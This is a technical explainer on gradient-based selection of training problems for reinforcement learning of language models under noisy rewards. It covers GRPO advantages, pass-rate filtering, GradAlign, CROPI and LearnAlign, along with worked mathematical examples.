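# Gradient-based data selection for reinforcement learning of language models with unreliable rewards and skewed training data

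## Training on rewards, and why the choice of problems matters

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that its parameters determine. Reinforcement learning is one way to adjust those parameters. The model attempts a problem several times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Developers use it mainly where a program can check the result, such as math problems with a known final answer or code that has to pass unit tests. This setting is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

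Some training problems improve the model, many do nothing, and some make it worse. Gradient-based data selection methods try to sort them before training. They compute the parameter change that each candidate problem would cause and keep the problems whose change points the same way as a target direction, which usually comes from a small set of trusted problems. So far, a few papers from 2025 and 2026 have applied these methods to reinforcement learning of language models, mostly on mathematics and with models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

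### From rollouts to an update

In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, meaning a distribution over answers to a given problem. Each training step starts with a batch of problems. The policy generates several complete answers to each problem, called rollouts, and a grader gives each rollout a reward, here usually 1 if the final answer matches a reference answer and 0 if it does not. The share of rollouts that receive a reward of 1 is the problem's pass rate. The algorithm converts rewards into advantages, which measure how each rollout's reward compares with the average for its problem. It then updates the parameters to make rollouts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. The next step uses the updated policy, so the rollouts change during training even if the problems stay the same.

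The older standard algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), obtained its average from a second neural network that learned to predict rewards. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) pointed out that this network is typically about as large as the policy itself, and that it is hard to train when only the last token of an answer receives a reward. The paper's replacement, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), drops the second network and uses the mean reward of the rollouts on the same problem. For k rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_k and mean r̄, the advantage of rollout j is

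$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \bar r}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(r_i - \bar r)^2}}$$

that is, the distance of its reward from the group mean, in units of the group's standard deviation.

If one of four rollouts is correct and the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean reward is 0.25. The correct rollout is 0.75 above the mean and each wrong one is 0.25 below, so the variance is (0.5625 + 3 × 0.0625) / 4 = 0.1875 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. The correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58, and the four advantages sum to zero. Rewards of 1 and −1, which some systems use, give the same advantages, because subtracting the mean removes the offset and dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale.

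The advantages then act as weights. Leaving out some safeguards, Yang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *GradAlign*, write the gradient that a problem x contributes as

$$g(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} A_j \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x)$$

where θ stands for the parameters, π_θ for the policy and y_j for the j-th rollout. The term ∇_θ log π_θ(y_j | x) is the direction in parameter space that raises the (log-)probability of rollout y_j fastest. In the example, the update is a strong push towards the one correct rollout and three weaker pushes away from the wrong ones. The sum is an estimate of the policy gradient, the direction that raises expected reward fastest. Every token in a rollout carries the same advantage, so a rollout that reaches the right number through a faulty argument gets full credit for the argument too.

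If all k rollouts are correct, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. The same happens if all k are wrong. The denominator is also zero in these cases, so implementations add a small constant to it or set the advantages to zero. A problem that the policy always or never solves therefore uses rollouts but produces no update from its rewards. The original version of GRPO also penalizes drift from a reference model, and that term can still move the parameters.

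More rollouts make it less likely that every attempt at a hard problem fails, which would produce no update. If a problem's true pass rate is 5%, all attempts fail about 44% of the time with 16 rollouts. With 64 rollouts, the number that *DeepSeekMath* used per question, this happens about 4% of the time.

### Where unhelpful problems come from

Problems that experts have written and checked are expensive, so developers who want very many problems collect them automatically. The version of WebInstruct that Yang and colleagues used, for example, contains about 808,000 problems from internet sources. They describe many of these as on the right subject and correctly graded, but too simple for a model to learn much from.

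Other problems come with a wrong reference answer. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) describes such errors as unavoidable in practice because qualified annotators are scarce. It distinguishes wrong answers that the policy's own rollouts can produce from those they can't. Under GRPO, if no rollout produces the wrong reference answer, all rewards are 0 and the problem has no effect on training. If some rollouts do produce it, training makes that wrong answer more likely. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that accuracy falls steadily as the share of incorrect annotations rises.

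The grader can make mistakes even when the reference answer is right. A rule-based grader has to recognise that two expressions are equal, which is difficult when answers are formulas, fractions and roots. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance Seed and Tsinghua University, rewrote its problems to avoid this. Where the answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the new version asks for a + b + c, so that the grader only compares integers. *DAPO* also found that length limits caused errors, because the system cut off and penalised rollouts that ran too long, including those whose reasoning was sound up to that point.

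Developers often use another language model to judge answers that no simple rule can grade. According to Yang and colleagues, these judges make mistakes on ambiguous problems and on problems beyond their own ability, and the affected problems often have middling pass rates. This pattern complicates the usual method of cleaning up a problem set.

### Filtering by pass rate

That method keeps only the problems that the policy solves some of the time. *DAPO* uses a version called dynamic sampling, which draws problems, generates 16 rollouts for each, discards every problem on which all or none are correct, and keeps drawing until the batch is full. Without the filter, the effective batch shrinks during training as more problems reach a pass rate of 1. *DAPO* added its techniques to plain GRPO one after another, on a model with 32 billion parameters. Dynamic sampling came last and raised accuracy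 on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) from 42% to 50%. This was the largest gain from any one technique, though the size of each gain depends on the order in which the techniques were added. The filter is still in use. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) trains with it by default, and *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) builds on it.

Stricter versions rank the surviving problems and give priority to those with pass rates close to 50%. *LearnAlign* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate, as one part of its score. This quantity is largest at p = 0.5 and zero at p = 0 and p = 1. It is also the variance of a reward that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so the example above, with p = 0.25, had a variance of 0.1875.

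One objection to the filter is that it wastes hard problems. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) notes that with a fixed number of rollouts, hard problems usually produce no successes and drop out, so training concentrates on a narrow band of medium difficulty. It proposes sampling more rollouts for hard problems. This gives a better estimate of the pass rate, but even an exact pass rate carries no information about the direction of the update.

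Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 12 but the reference answer says 15. Three of four rollouts end in 12 and one ends in 15. The wrong rollout gets a reward of 1 and the three right ones get 0, so the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58 as before, and the update pushes the policy towards 15 and away from 12. With the correct reference answer, the advantages would be −1.73 for the rollout ending in 15 and +0.58 for each of the others, and the update would be the exact opposite. The pass rate is 25% with the wrong reference answer and 75% with the correct one. Both are well within the middle band and give the same p(1 − p) of 0.1875, so a pass-rate filter is as likely to keep the problem with the wrong reference answer as with the correct one.

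A grader that assigns rewards by coin toss is an even worse case for the filter. The pass rate settles near the supposedly ideal 50%, but the advantages are unrelated to the quality of the answers. A problem can also be free of errors and still be irrelevant to the target task. For example, a well-posed geometry question that the model solves half the time may not help it get better at number puzzles. In all of these cases, the gradient g(x) contains the information that the pass rate lacks, because it depends on which rollouts received the reward and on how the parameters would have to change to make those rollouts more likely.

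### Selecting by direction

Gradient-based selection uses that information. The procedure below follows Yang and colleagues and uses the sizes from their standard setting. Other methods change one or more of the steps.

1. Choose a target. This is usually a validation set, a small collection of problems with trustworthy answers that represents the task the model should improve at. Yang and colleagues use at most 200 problems. For competition mathematics they took the 2022 papers of the American Mathematics Competitions.

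2. Estimate the target's gradient. The current policy generates rollouts on each validation problem, typically 16, and the grader scores them. The formula for g(x) then gives one gradient per problem, and the average of these gradients is the target direction. The parameters stay as they are during this step.

3. Estimate each candidate's gradient in the same way. One round covers a candidate pool of 5,120 problems, again with 16 rollouts per problem.

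4. Rank the candidates and keep the top share. The alignment score of a candidate is the cosine similarity between its gradient and the target direction, a number that is 1 when the two point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. In the standard setting the best quarter survives, 1,280 problems.

5. Train on the survivors and repeat. The policy goes through ordinary GRPO updates on the selected problems, now with 128 rollouts each. After ten updates the procedure returns to step 2, because the policy has changed and both sets of gradients have changed with it.

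The validation set supplies only a direction, and the policy learns only from problems in the large pool. A few dozen trusted problems can therefore steer training on thousands of others without the model having the chance to memorise the trusted ones.

Candidates with a pass rate of 0 or 1 have a gradient of zero, and *LESSER* (2026), a later paper that reuses the set-up of *GradAlign*, gives them an alignment score of zero. They rank below every candidate whose gradient points even slightly towards the target and above those whose gradient points away from it. As long as enough candidates have positive scores to fill the quota, the ranking excludes candidates with a pass rate of 0 or 1 without a separate filter. In the example with the two reference answers, the two versions of the problem would receive scores of equal size and opposite sign.

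### Ancestry in supervised learning

Researchers used gradients to judge training examples before they applied the idea to language models. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, which estimates how much each training example affected a network's loss (the error that training tries to reduce) on a given test example. TracIn adds up the agreement between the two examples' gradients at several saved stages of training. Examples that lower the test loss are called "proponents" and those that raise it "opponents". To test whether TracIn could find labelling errors, the researchers changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and ranked all the examples by their influence on their own loss. The first 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared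 with less than half for two other methods. However, this test needs no trusted data, and an example's influence on its own loss is different from its agreement with a validation set.

*Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2018) had used agreement with a validation set two years earlier. It addressed a contradiction in methods that choose examples by their loss. These methods should favour low-loss examples when labels are noisy, because those are more likely to be clean, but high-loss examples when some classes are rare, because high loss is typical of rare classes. Neither rule works when a training set is both noisy and imbalanced, and the paper argued that the problem is ill-defined without a small, clean, unbiased validation set that defines the goal of training. Its algorithm weights each example in a batch by how well its gradient agrees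 with the gradient of the validation set, and gives zero weight to examples that disagree.

The experiments supported this with a qualification. With 40% of CIFAR-10 labels switched to random other classes, the method reached 86.9% accuracy and ordinary training reached 68.0%, but random weights reached 86.1%, so the gradients account for little of that gain. When the wrong labels all pointed to a single class, the method reached 86.7% and random weights only 69.5%. Even there, an ordinary network reached 85.2% when it stopped training early and then trained a little more on the same clean images.

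*LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to instruction tuning of large language models, which is supervised training on pairs of instructions and replies. From a pool of about 270,000 examples, they selected the 5% whose gradients agreed best with those of a few target examples, as few as nine for one benchmark. Training on that 5% often beat training on the whole pool. The method is circular, because the gradients used to select the data depend on the state of the model, which itself depends on the data selected. To get around this, they first trained the model briefly on a random sample and computed the gradients from copies of the model saved during that run.

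Reinforcement learning makes the circularity harder to avoid. A supervised example includes the target text, so its gradient can be computed directly, but a reinforcement learning problem comes only with a grader. Its gradient has to be computed from rollouts, which would be different after a few hundred more policy updates. Three methods nevertheless apply gradient-based selection to reinforcement learning. LearnAlign (Li and colleagues, June 2025) compares the training problems with one another and needs no trusted problems. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, October 2025) introduced CROPI, which compares candidates with a validation set but computes the gradients from rollouts stored before training. GradAlign (February 2026) also uses a validation set, but generates fresh rollouts in every round of selection.

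## What agreement between gradients measures

The most direct way to find out whether a problem is useful would be to train a copy of the policy on it and test the copy on the validation set. Yang and colleagues rule this out because it would take too much computation, with a separate update and evaluation for each of several thousand candidates. Measured accuracy is also coarse. On 200 problems with one answer each, it changes in steps of half a percentage point, and a single update on one problem will often not change it at all. The alignment score instead uses calculus to predict the result of this experiment.

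### The first-order argument

Let J(θ) be the expected accuracy of the policy on the validation set, that is, the probability that a rollout is correct, averaged over the validation problems. Unlike measured accuracy, J changes smoothly with the parameters. One step of plain gradient ascent on problem x with learning rate η moves the parameters from θ to θ + η g(x). A first-order Taylor expansion then gives

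$$J(\theta + \eta\, g(x)) - J(\theta) \;\approx\; \eta\, \langle \nabla J(\theta),\, g(x) \rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. The step should raise validation accuracy if the inner product is positive and lower it if the inner product is negative. Garima and colleagues built TracIn on the same expansion, with a loss in place of accuracy. Zhu and colleagues applied the expansion to reinforcement learning and defined the influence of a training problem on a test problem as the inner product of the two problems' policy gradients.

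The expansion holds only for small steps. *Reciprocity in Machine Learning* (2022) gives the neglected remainder as order η², where η is the learning rate, so halving η halves the predicted gain and cuts the remainder to about a quarter. The derivation also assumes that training visits one example at a time and follows the raw gradient. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, calls both assumptions unrealistic.

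The argument still mostly holds for batches if the optimizer is plain gradient ascent. The update is then the average of the gradients in the batch, and its inner product with ∇J is the average of the individual inner products, so each problem contributes separately. This average ignores interactions between problems. For example, two nearly identical problems both receive the full score, although the second may add little once the policy has learned from the first.

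A problem also affects training after its own update, because it changes the starting point of all later updates and, in reinforcement learning, the rollouts that the policy later generates. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied these delayed effects in *RL-IF*, using PPO on simulated control tasks. In LunarLander, where the policy lands a small spacecraft, they found samples that steadied the craft and helped in the long run but looked harmful when judged by their immediate effect. On two simulated robots, they removed subsets of the training data, retrained over two rounds and compared the outcome with the predictions. One-step gradient products had rank correlations of 0.055 and 0.138 with the true effects. An estimate that followed each sample through the later updates had correlations of 0.191 and 0.218, which are better but still low. Also accounting for the changed rollouts made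 almost no further difference.

GradAlign limits this issue by scoring often. In its standard setting, it spreads each round's selected problems over ten updates and uses each problem in only one, at most nine updates after the policy that scored it. Yang and colleagues argue that a first-order approximation is enough over so few updates. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, found some support for this in supervised training. On small image classifiers, their estimates ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly when few updates remained until the evaluation. The ranking got worse with more remaining updates and with higher learning rates. However, their formula matched the optimizer, and GradAlign's does not.

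### What Adam does to the argument

Developers rarely train language models with plain gradient ascent. Yang and colleagues use AdamW, a version of the Adam optimizer, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its past gradients (m) and one of their squares (v). It moves each parameter by

$$\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}$$

where the hats mark a correction for the first few steps and ε is a small constant. A parameter whose gradients have been large therefore gets a small multiplier, and one whose gradients have been small gets a large one. AdamW also shrinks all parameters slightly at every step, which is the same for every candidate.

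If the multipliers stay fixed, they form a diagonal matrix P, and the step on problem x follows P g(x) instead of g(x). The predicted gain is then proportional to ⟨∇J, P g(x)⟩. The past gradients in m add the same amount to every candidate's predicted gain, so they don't affect the ranking by inner product at that step, but P can change it.

In a model with two parameters, a candidate problem with gradient (2, −1) and a target direction of (1, 1) have an inner product of 2 − 1 = +1, so the problem looks helpful. But if the first parameter's past gradients were ten times as large as the second's, so that Adam divides the first parameter's gradient by 10 and leaves the other unchanged, the actual step points along (0.2, −1). Its inner product with the target is −0.8, so training on the problem would lower validation accuracy.

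*OPUS* (2026), a selection method for pre-training, points out that scores from raw gradients implicitly assume the geometry of plain gradient descent. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) expresses the alternatives as one formula with different choices of a matrix P. The identity matrix gives plain gradient alignment, a diagonal matrix gives the Adam version, and the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives gives classical influence functions. According to *OptiSelect* (2026), most older methods, including TracIn, assume plain gradient descent, while LESS corrects for Adam's squared gradients.

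LESS transforms the candidates' gradients as Adam would but leaves the validation gradients unchanged, because only the candidates go through the optimizer. This makes the method more circular, since Adam's running averages, m and v, depend on the data the model has already seen, and LESS takes both from the short warm-up run. GradAlign selects data in the middle of training, so suitable running averages exist from the second round on, but it still compares raw gradients.

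Even the corrected score is approximate. *SAFE-DRIFT* describes fixed multipliers as a proxy, and Deng and colleagues explain one reason. The denominator of Adam's step depends on v, which includes the square of the candidate's own gradient, so the step is not a linear function of that gradient. Removing an example from a batch therefore does more than subtract that example's contribution.

Deng and colleagues also measured how much the mismatch matters. In each test, they left one example out of one update, retrained, and compared the actual change in validation loss with the predictions of two formulas, one derived for plain gradient descent and one for AdamW. For GPT-2 at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.48 for the plain formula and 0.84 for the AdamW formula. For Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuned on instructions at a learning rate of 5 ×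 10⁻⁷, the correlations were 0.33 and 0.67. They fell to 0.16 and 0.28 at a learning rate twelve times as high.

The AdamW formula's better predictions also improved data selection during training, producing better models than the plain formula in all four settings tested. In a breakdown of the errors on a small image classifier, the optimizer's share grew as the learning rate fell and as fewer updates remained. Frequent rescoring at a low learning rate, as in GradAlign, therefore reduces the error from the Taylor expansion, and the optimizer accounts for a larger share of the remaining error.

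All of these experiments are supervised, and Deng and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to future work. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their derivation, which assumes plain gradient descent, although their method worked in experiments with Adam. The raw-gradient score can evidently be useful without being accurate. The first-order argument is a reason to expect the score to carry information about a problem's value, but it does not guarantee that the score ranks problems correctly under Adam.

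### Why the GRPO gradient can stand in for accuracy

The argument also depends on ∇J, the gradient of expected accuracy, but a selection method has only GRPO gradients computed from a few rollouts. Yang and colleagues prove two theorems that connect the two. Both theorems assume that the rollouts come from the current policy and that rewards are 0 or 1. They ignore the penalty for drifting from a reference model and GRPO's clipping, which limits how far one batch of rollouts can move the policy. These omissions matter little at the time of scoring, because the experiments use no drift penalty and clipping has no effect until the policy has moved away from the one that generated the rollouts.

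For a single problem x, let p be the pass rate under the current policy and ∇p its gradient, the direction that raises p fastest. The first theorem covers advantages that are correct on average and not divided by the standard deviation. With these advantages, the policy gradient estimate is an unbiased estimate of ∇p. To see why, let s_j = ∇_θ log π_θ(y_j | x) be the gradient of the log-probability of rollout j, which appears in the formula for g(x). The probabilities of all possible answers always sum to 1, so the expected value of s_j is zero. Subtracting a baseline from every reward therefore leaves the expected gradient unchanged, as long as the baseline for a rollout does not depend on that rollout.

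GRPO's baseline breaks this condition slightly, because the group mean r̄ includes the rollout's own reward. If r̄₋ⱼ is the mean of the other k − 1 rewards, then

$$r_j - \bar r = \left(1-\tfrac1k\right)\left(r_j - \bar r_{-j}\right)$$

The expected gradient shrinks to (1 − 1/k)∇p but keeps its direction. With 16 rollouts, it is 15/16 of ∇p. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) derives the same factor by fixing the number of correct rollouts and then averaging over that number.

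The second theorem adds the division by the group's standard deviation, as in actual GRPO. For k ≥ 2 independent rollouts and the resulting gradient ĝ(x),

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g(x)] = c(x)\,\nabla p, \qquad c(x) \ge 0$$

and c(x) is strictly positive whenever p lies between 0 and 1. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the expected length of a problem's gradient and leaves its expected direction alone.

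The proof starts from two averages. The expected value of s_j is zero, as above, and the expected value of r_j s_j is ∇p. Since r_j is either 1 or 0, the second average comes only from correct rollouts, and the wrong ones have to make up the difference to zero:

$$\mathbb{E}[s_j \mid r_j = 1] = \frac{\nabla p}{p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[s_j \mid r_j = 0] = -\frac{\nabla p}{1-p}$$

The average correct rollout thus points along ∇p, and the average wrong one points in the opposite direction. This is the step that needs binary rewards, because two possible rewards give only two group averages, and both lie on the same line.

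Now suppose that n of the k rollouts are correct. Each correct one is 1 − n/k above the mean and each wrong one is n/k below it. Weighting the two averages accordingly and adding them up gives

$$n\left(1-\frac nk\right)\frac{\nabla p}{p} + (k-n)\,\frac nk\,\frac{\nabla p}{1-p} = \frac{n(k-n)}{k\,p(1-p)}\,\nabla p$$

GRPO divides this sum by k and by the group's standard deviation, d_n = √(n(k−n))/k. With binary rewards the standard deviation depends only on n, so for a given n, dividing by it changes the vector's length but not its direction. Ignoring the small constant in the denominator, the result is d_n ∇p / (p(1−p)). Averaging over n then gives a positive multiple of ∇p, because groups that are all correct or all wrong contribute nothing and every other value of n contributes a positive multiple.

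Davis and Recht (2025) independently reached a matching result in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* by asking which quantity GRPO maximizes. With many rollouts, that quantity is close to 2 arcsin √p instead of p. On a single problem, raising one also raises the other. As the number of rollouts grows, c(x) approaches the slope of 2 arcsin √p, which is 1/√(p(1−p)).

With several problems, the different goals can lead to different results, and Davis and Recht consider the practical effect hard to guess. The slope is lowest at a pass rate of 50% and rises towards 0% and 100%. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) therefore finds that the division gives extra weight to progress on the easiest and hardest problems. This weighting affects the target direction, which is an average over validation problems.

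Suppose that a validation set has two problems with pass rates of 50% and 5%, and that their pass-rate gradients are perpendicular and equal in length. The gradient of average accuracy is then at 45 degrees to each. With 16 rollouts, c(x) is about 1.93 for the first problem and 3.27 for the second, so the average GRPO gradient is 59 degrees from the first problem's gradient and 31 degrees from the second's. It is 14 degrees from the gradient of average accuracy. The theorem therefore guarantees the direction for each problem but not for the whole validation set. Computing the target without dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards would remove the discrepancy, because every problem would then have the same factor, 1 − 1/k.

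Both theorems concern expected values. A gradient from 16 actual rollouts also contains sampling error, which can be much larger than these 14 degrees.

### When rewards are not binary

A grader may also give partial credit, for example for the share of unit tests that a program passes. Yang and colleagues show with a small example that the second theorem then fails. A policy chooses among three actions with equal probability, and the actions earn rewards of 0, 1 and 3. The policy has one adjustable parameter per action, and raising it makes that action more likely. The mean reward is 4/3, and the gradient of expected reward is

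$$\nabla J = \tfrac19\,(-4,\,-1,\,5)$$

which raises the third action, lowers the first and also lowers the second a little, since its reward of 1 is below the mean.

With groups of two rollouts, the group mean lies halfway between the two rewards and the standard deviation is half their difference. The better rollout therefore always gets an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, whether the rewards are 0 and 1 or 0 and 3. Averaged over all pairs, the normalized gradient is

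$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g] = \tfrac19\,(-2,\,0,\,2)$$

The second action wins against the first and loses to the third, so its parameter stays where it is.

The two vectors are not multiples of each other, so the counterexample holds. The angle between them is small, about 11 degrees, since their cosine is (8 + 10)/√(42 × 8) ≈ 0.98. If the third reward is 100 instead of 3, the normalized gradient stays the same and the angle grows to about 30 degrees. The angle could be smaller or larger in a full language model with many possible answers and reward levels. Dropping the division avoids the problem, because the baseline argument holds for rewards of any size.

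### Inner product or cosine

The first-order argument leads to an inner product, but GradAlign ranks candidates by cosine similarity, which divides the inner product by the lengths of both vectors. The target's length is the same for all candidates, so it doesn't affect their order. The choice between the two measures therefore depends on whether a long candidate gradient should count for more than a short one. With a target direction of (3, 4), which has length 5, four candidates compare as follows.

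| Candidate gradient | Length | Inner product with target | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| (10, 0) | 10 | 30 | 0.6 |
| (−4, 3) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| (−0.3, −0.4) | 0.5 | −2.5 | −1 |

The inner product ranks (10, 0) first, while the cosine ranks (0.6, 0.8) first. For a single plain gradient step with a fixed learning rate, the inner product is the right measure, and (10, 0) gives six times the gain. But it also moves the parameters ten times as far, and most of that movement does not contribute to the gain. Per unit of distance moved, (0.6, 0.8) gains 5 and (10, 0) gains 3. The two measures always agree on the sign, so keeping every candidate with a positive score would select the same problems under either one. The selections can differ when the method keeps a fixed share of candidates from the top of the ranking.

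Yang and colleagues justify the cosine by saying that gradients are normalized in practice, so direction matters more than magnitude. This is only partly convincing, because an optimizer such as Adam rescales the gradient of the whole batch, not the gradient of each problem. If a batch contains the gradients (0.6, 0.8) and (10, 0), their sum is (10.6, 0.8), which points almost exactly along the longer one and has a cosine of 0.66 with the target. Scaling each gradient to length 1 before adding would give (1.6, 0.8) and a cosine of 0.89. GRPO does put each problem's advantages on a common scale, but it multiplies them by log-probability gradients that can still have very different lengths. A problem with a long gradient therefore affects the update more than its cosine suggests.

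A better reason to use the cosine is that the size of a gradient often reflects things other than usefulness. Zhu and colleagues switch from the inner product to the cosine because answer length and pass rate distort the gradient's size. Xia and colleagues had done the same because inner products favoured short training examples. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) also describes outliers in supervised training whose very large gradients lead to overestimates of their influence.

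Unreliable rewards make such outliers more harmful. Suppose a problem with meaningless rewards has a gradient of length 20 and, by chance, a cosine of 0.1 with a target of length 5. Its inner product with the target is 10. A sound problem with a gradient of length 2 and a cosine of 0.8 has an inner product of only 8, so it ranks lower.

Yang and colleagues compared cosine with inner product by training Qwen3-8B-Base, a model with about 8 billion parameters, on the problems from *DAPO*, with the rewards on half of the problems replaced by coin tosses. After 100 updates, the policy trained on problems selected by cosine was more accurate than the one trained on problems selected by inner product, probably because cosine scores separated intact from corrupted problems more clearly at different stages of training. This result supports the choice of cosine better than the remark about normalization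 does. However, it covers only one model and one kind of error, and coin tosses favour cosine because they don't push the gradients in a consistent direction.

The cosine can also give a high score to a gradient that is too small to matter. In the example above, a gradient of (0.0006, 0.0008) would score a perfect 1, although training on it would change almost nothing. LearnAlign partly compensates by including the pass-rate term p(1 − p) in its score.

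### Which rewards have to be right

In the first-order argument, ∇J has to point towards higher accuracy, so the grader must be right about the validation problems. The candidate's gradient g(x) only has to match the update that training on x would produce. Scoring and training use the same grader and reference answer, so any error in the reward affects both, and the prediction is as valid for a wrongly graded problem as for a correctly graded one.

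The method can therefore work on a pool with unreliable rewards without first identifying which rewards are wrong. A wrong reference answer can reverse a problem's gradient, as in the earlier example, which flips the sign of its score. If rewards are assigned by coin toss, the expected gradient is zero because no change to the policy can raise the expected reward. Any gradient computed from a group of rollouts is then sampling noise. Yang and colleagues expect the gradients of misjudged problems to be nearly at right angles to the target in many cases. Such problems rank low as long as the pool contains enough others whose gradients point towards the target.

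Errors in the validation set have no such safeguard. A wrong reference answer can reverse part of the target direction, which distorts every candidate's score, including those of correctly graded problems. The selection may even favour candidates that share the error. A person can check the validation set's 200 answers by hand, but not the 808,000 in WebInstruct.

A high score is also not evidence that a candidate problem's reference answer is correct. If the rollouts that match a wrong answer use methods that the validation problems require, the candidate's gradient can agree with the target, and GradAlign will keep the problem.

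## Choosing the direction to match

Errors in the target direction affect every candidate's score, so its source matters. GradAlign takes the direction from one trusted validation set, and CROPI combines several. LearnAlign uses the average gradient of the candidate pool.

### One validation set

This option follows the first-order argument most closely, because the average gradient over the validation set estimates ∇J for the task the model should improve at. However, someone has to collect the validation problems and check their answers.

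The validation set can be small. Yang and colleagues varied its size on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. GradAlign reached 32.7% accuracy with 10 validation problems, 32.1% with 30 and 34.0% with 100, while LearnAlign reached 28.2% without any. Going from 10 to 100 problems added only 1.3 points, and the dip at 30 suggests that chance accounts for part of these differences.

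Countdown is an easy case, though, because its problems are all of one kind. Suppose that the true gradients of the validation problems vary around the task's mean gradient with variance σ², and that estimating each one from k rollouts adds a variance of τ²/k. The average over n problems then has an expected squared error of

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma^2 + \frac{\tau^2}{k}\right)$$

More problems shrink both terms, while more rollouts shrink only the second. If the problems are nearly interchangeable, σ² is small, and ten problems with enough rollouts may be sufficient. Competition mathematics mixes algebra, geometry and combinatorics, so σ² is probably much larger, and only more problems can reduce the error it causes.

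Problems that the policy fails on every attempt don't contribute to the target direction, so if seven of ten problems fail this way, the direction comes from the other three. A good set therefore covers a range of difficulty and includes some problems that the policy will begin to solve only later in training.

Training directly on the trusted problems worked about as well on other competitions as selecting data at random from the large pool. Yang and colleagues tested this with the 2022 American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), which otherwise served as their validation set. Direct training raised accuracy on those problems to 74.1%, compared with 48.8% under GradAlign. On the 2023 AMC, however, direct training reached 61.5%, random selection 60.0% and GradAlign 64.2%. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, direct training reached 15.3%, random selection 17.2% and GradAlign 18.3%. Most of the gain on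 the 2022 problems was therefore probably memorisation.

### Several validation sets

A single average works less well when the target task has several parts. Suppose a validation set has nine algebra problems for every geometry problem, and the two kinds have perpendicular gradients of equal length. The target direction is then (0.9, 0.1). A pure algebra candidate has a cosine of 0.99 with it and a pure geometry candidate only 0.11, so the selection will contain almost no geometry.

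Zhu and colleagues keep the parts separate. CROPI computes one target direction per validation set, ranks the whole pool once for each, and merges the rankings by reciprocal rank fusion, a technique from information retrieval. If r_j(x) is the rank of problem x for validation set j, its combined score is

$$U(x) = \sum_j \frac{1}{r_j(x)}$$

and CROPI keeps the 10% of the pool with the highest scores.

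Ranks don't depend on the scale of the cosines, which can differ between validation sets and change during training. The highest cosine with the validation set from MATH, a collection of competition problems, was 0.22 in the first round of selection and about 0.55 in later rounds. If the cosines for another set had stayed near 0.22, averaging the two sets' cosines would have favoured MATH.

A top position in one ranking raises the score far more than good positions in all of them. A problem that ranks 1st for algebra and 4,000th for geometry scores 1.0003, while a problem that ranks 3rd for both scores 0.67. The usual version of reciprocal rank fusion adds a constant, typically 60, to every rank, which would change the scores to 0.017 and 0.032 and put the second problem ahead. CROPI leaves the constant out, so its selection is close to a union of the best candidates for each validation set.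 This suits a target with unrelated parts, but it gives little preference to problems that help with several parts at once.

Each validation set also counts equally in the combined ranking, regardless of its size. The sets in Zhu and colleagues' experiments contain at most 100 problems and, according to their main description, at most 20% of a benchmark. The 2024 AIME has 30 problems, so its validation set would have at most six. It was one of four sets used for the 7B model, which initially solved 8% of that benchmark. If the model had an 8% chance of solving each problem, all eight rollouts would fail on about half of the six, leaving about three problems to determine a quarter of the combined ranking.

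CROPI also improved the 7B model's results on benchmarks it didn't target. After 600 updates, the model averaged 58.6% on the four targeted benchmarks and 59.7% on two others, compared with 57.4% and 56.7% after training on the whole pool. For a 1.5B model that already produced long chains of reasoning, CROPI gained 0.8 points on the targeted benchmarks and lost 0.1 on the others. All of these benchmarks are mathematical, so the results don't show what happens to unrelated abilities.

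### The average of the pool

LearnAlign (Li et al., *Findings of the ACL*, July 2026) is meant for cases with no trusted set. It first trains the policy briefly on a random sample of problems to make the later gradient estimates more stable. This warm-up used 300 problems in the experiments on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. The warmed-up policy then generates several rollouts, typically eight, for every problem in the pool, which gives each problem a pass rate p.

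The next step computes a GRPO gradient for each problem and compresses it by random projection, which makes each coordinate of the compressed vector a random weighted sum of the original coordinates. This roughly preserves inner products between gradients, so there is no need to store billions of numbers per problem. To save computation, Li and colleagues use the gradient of only one correct rollout per problem. The average gradient over correct rollouts points along ∇p, so using just one keeps the expected direction but adds noise. A 3B model averaged 42.4% accuracy on five benchmarks with this method and 43.3% when the gradients used all rollouts.

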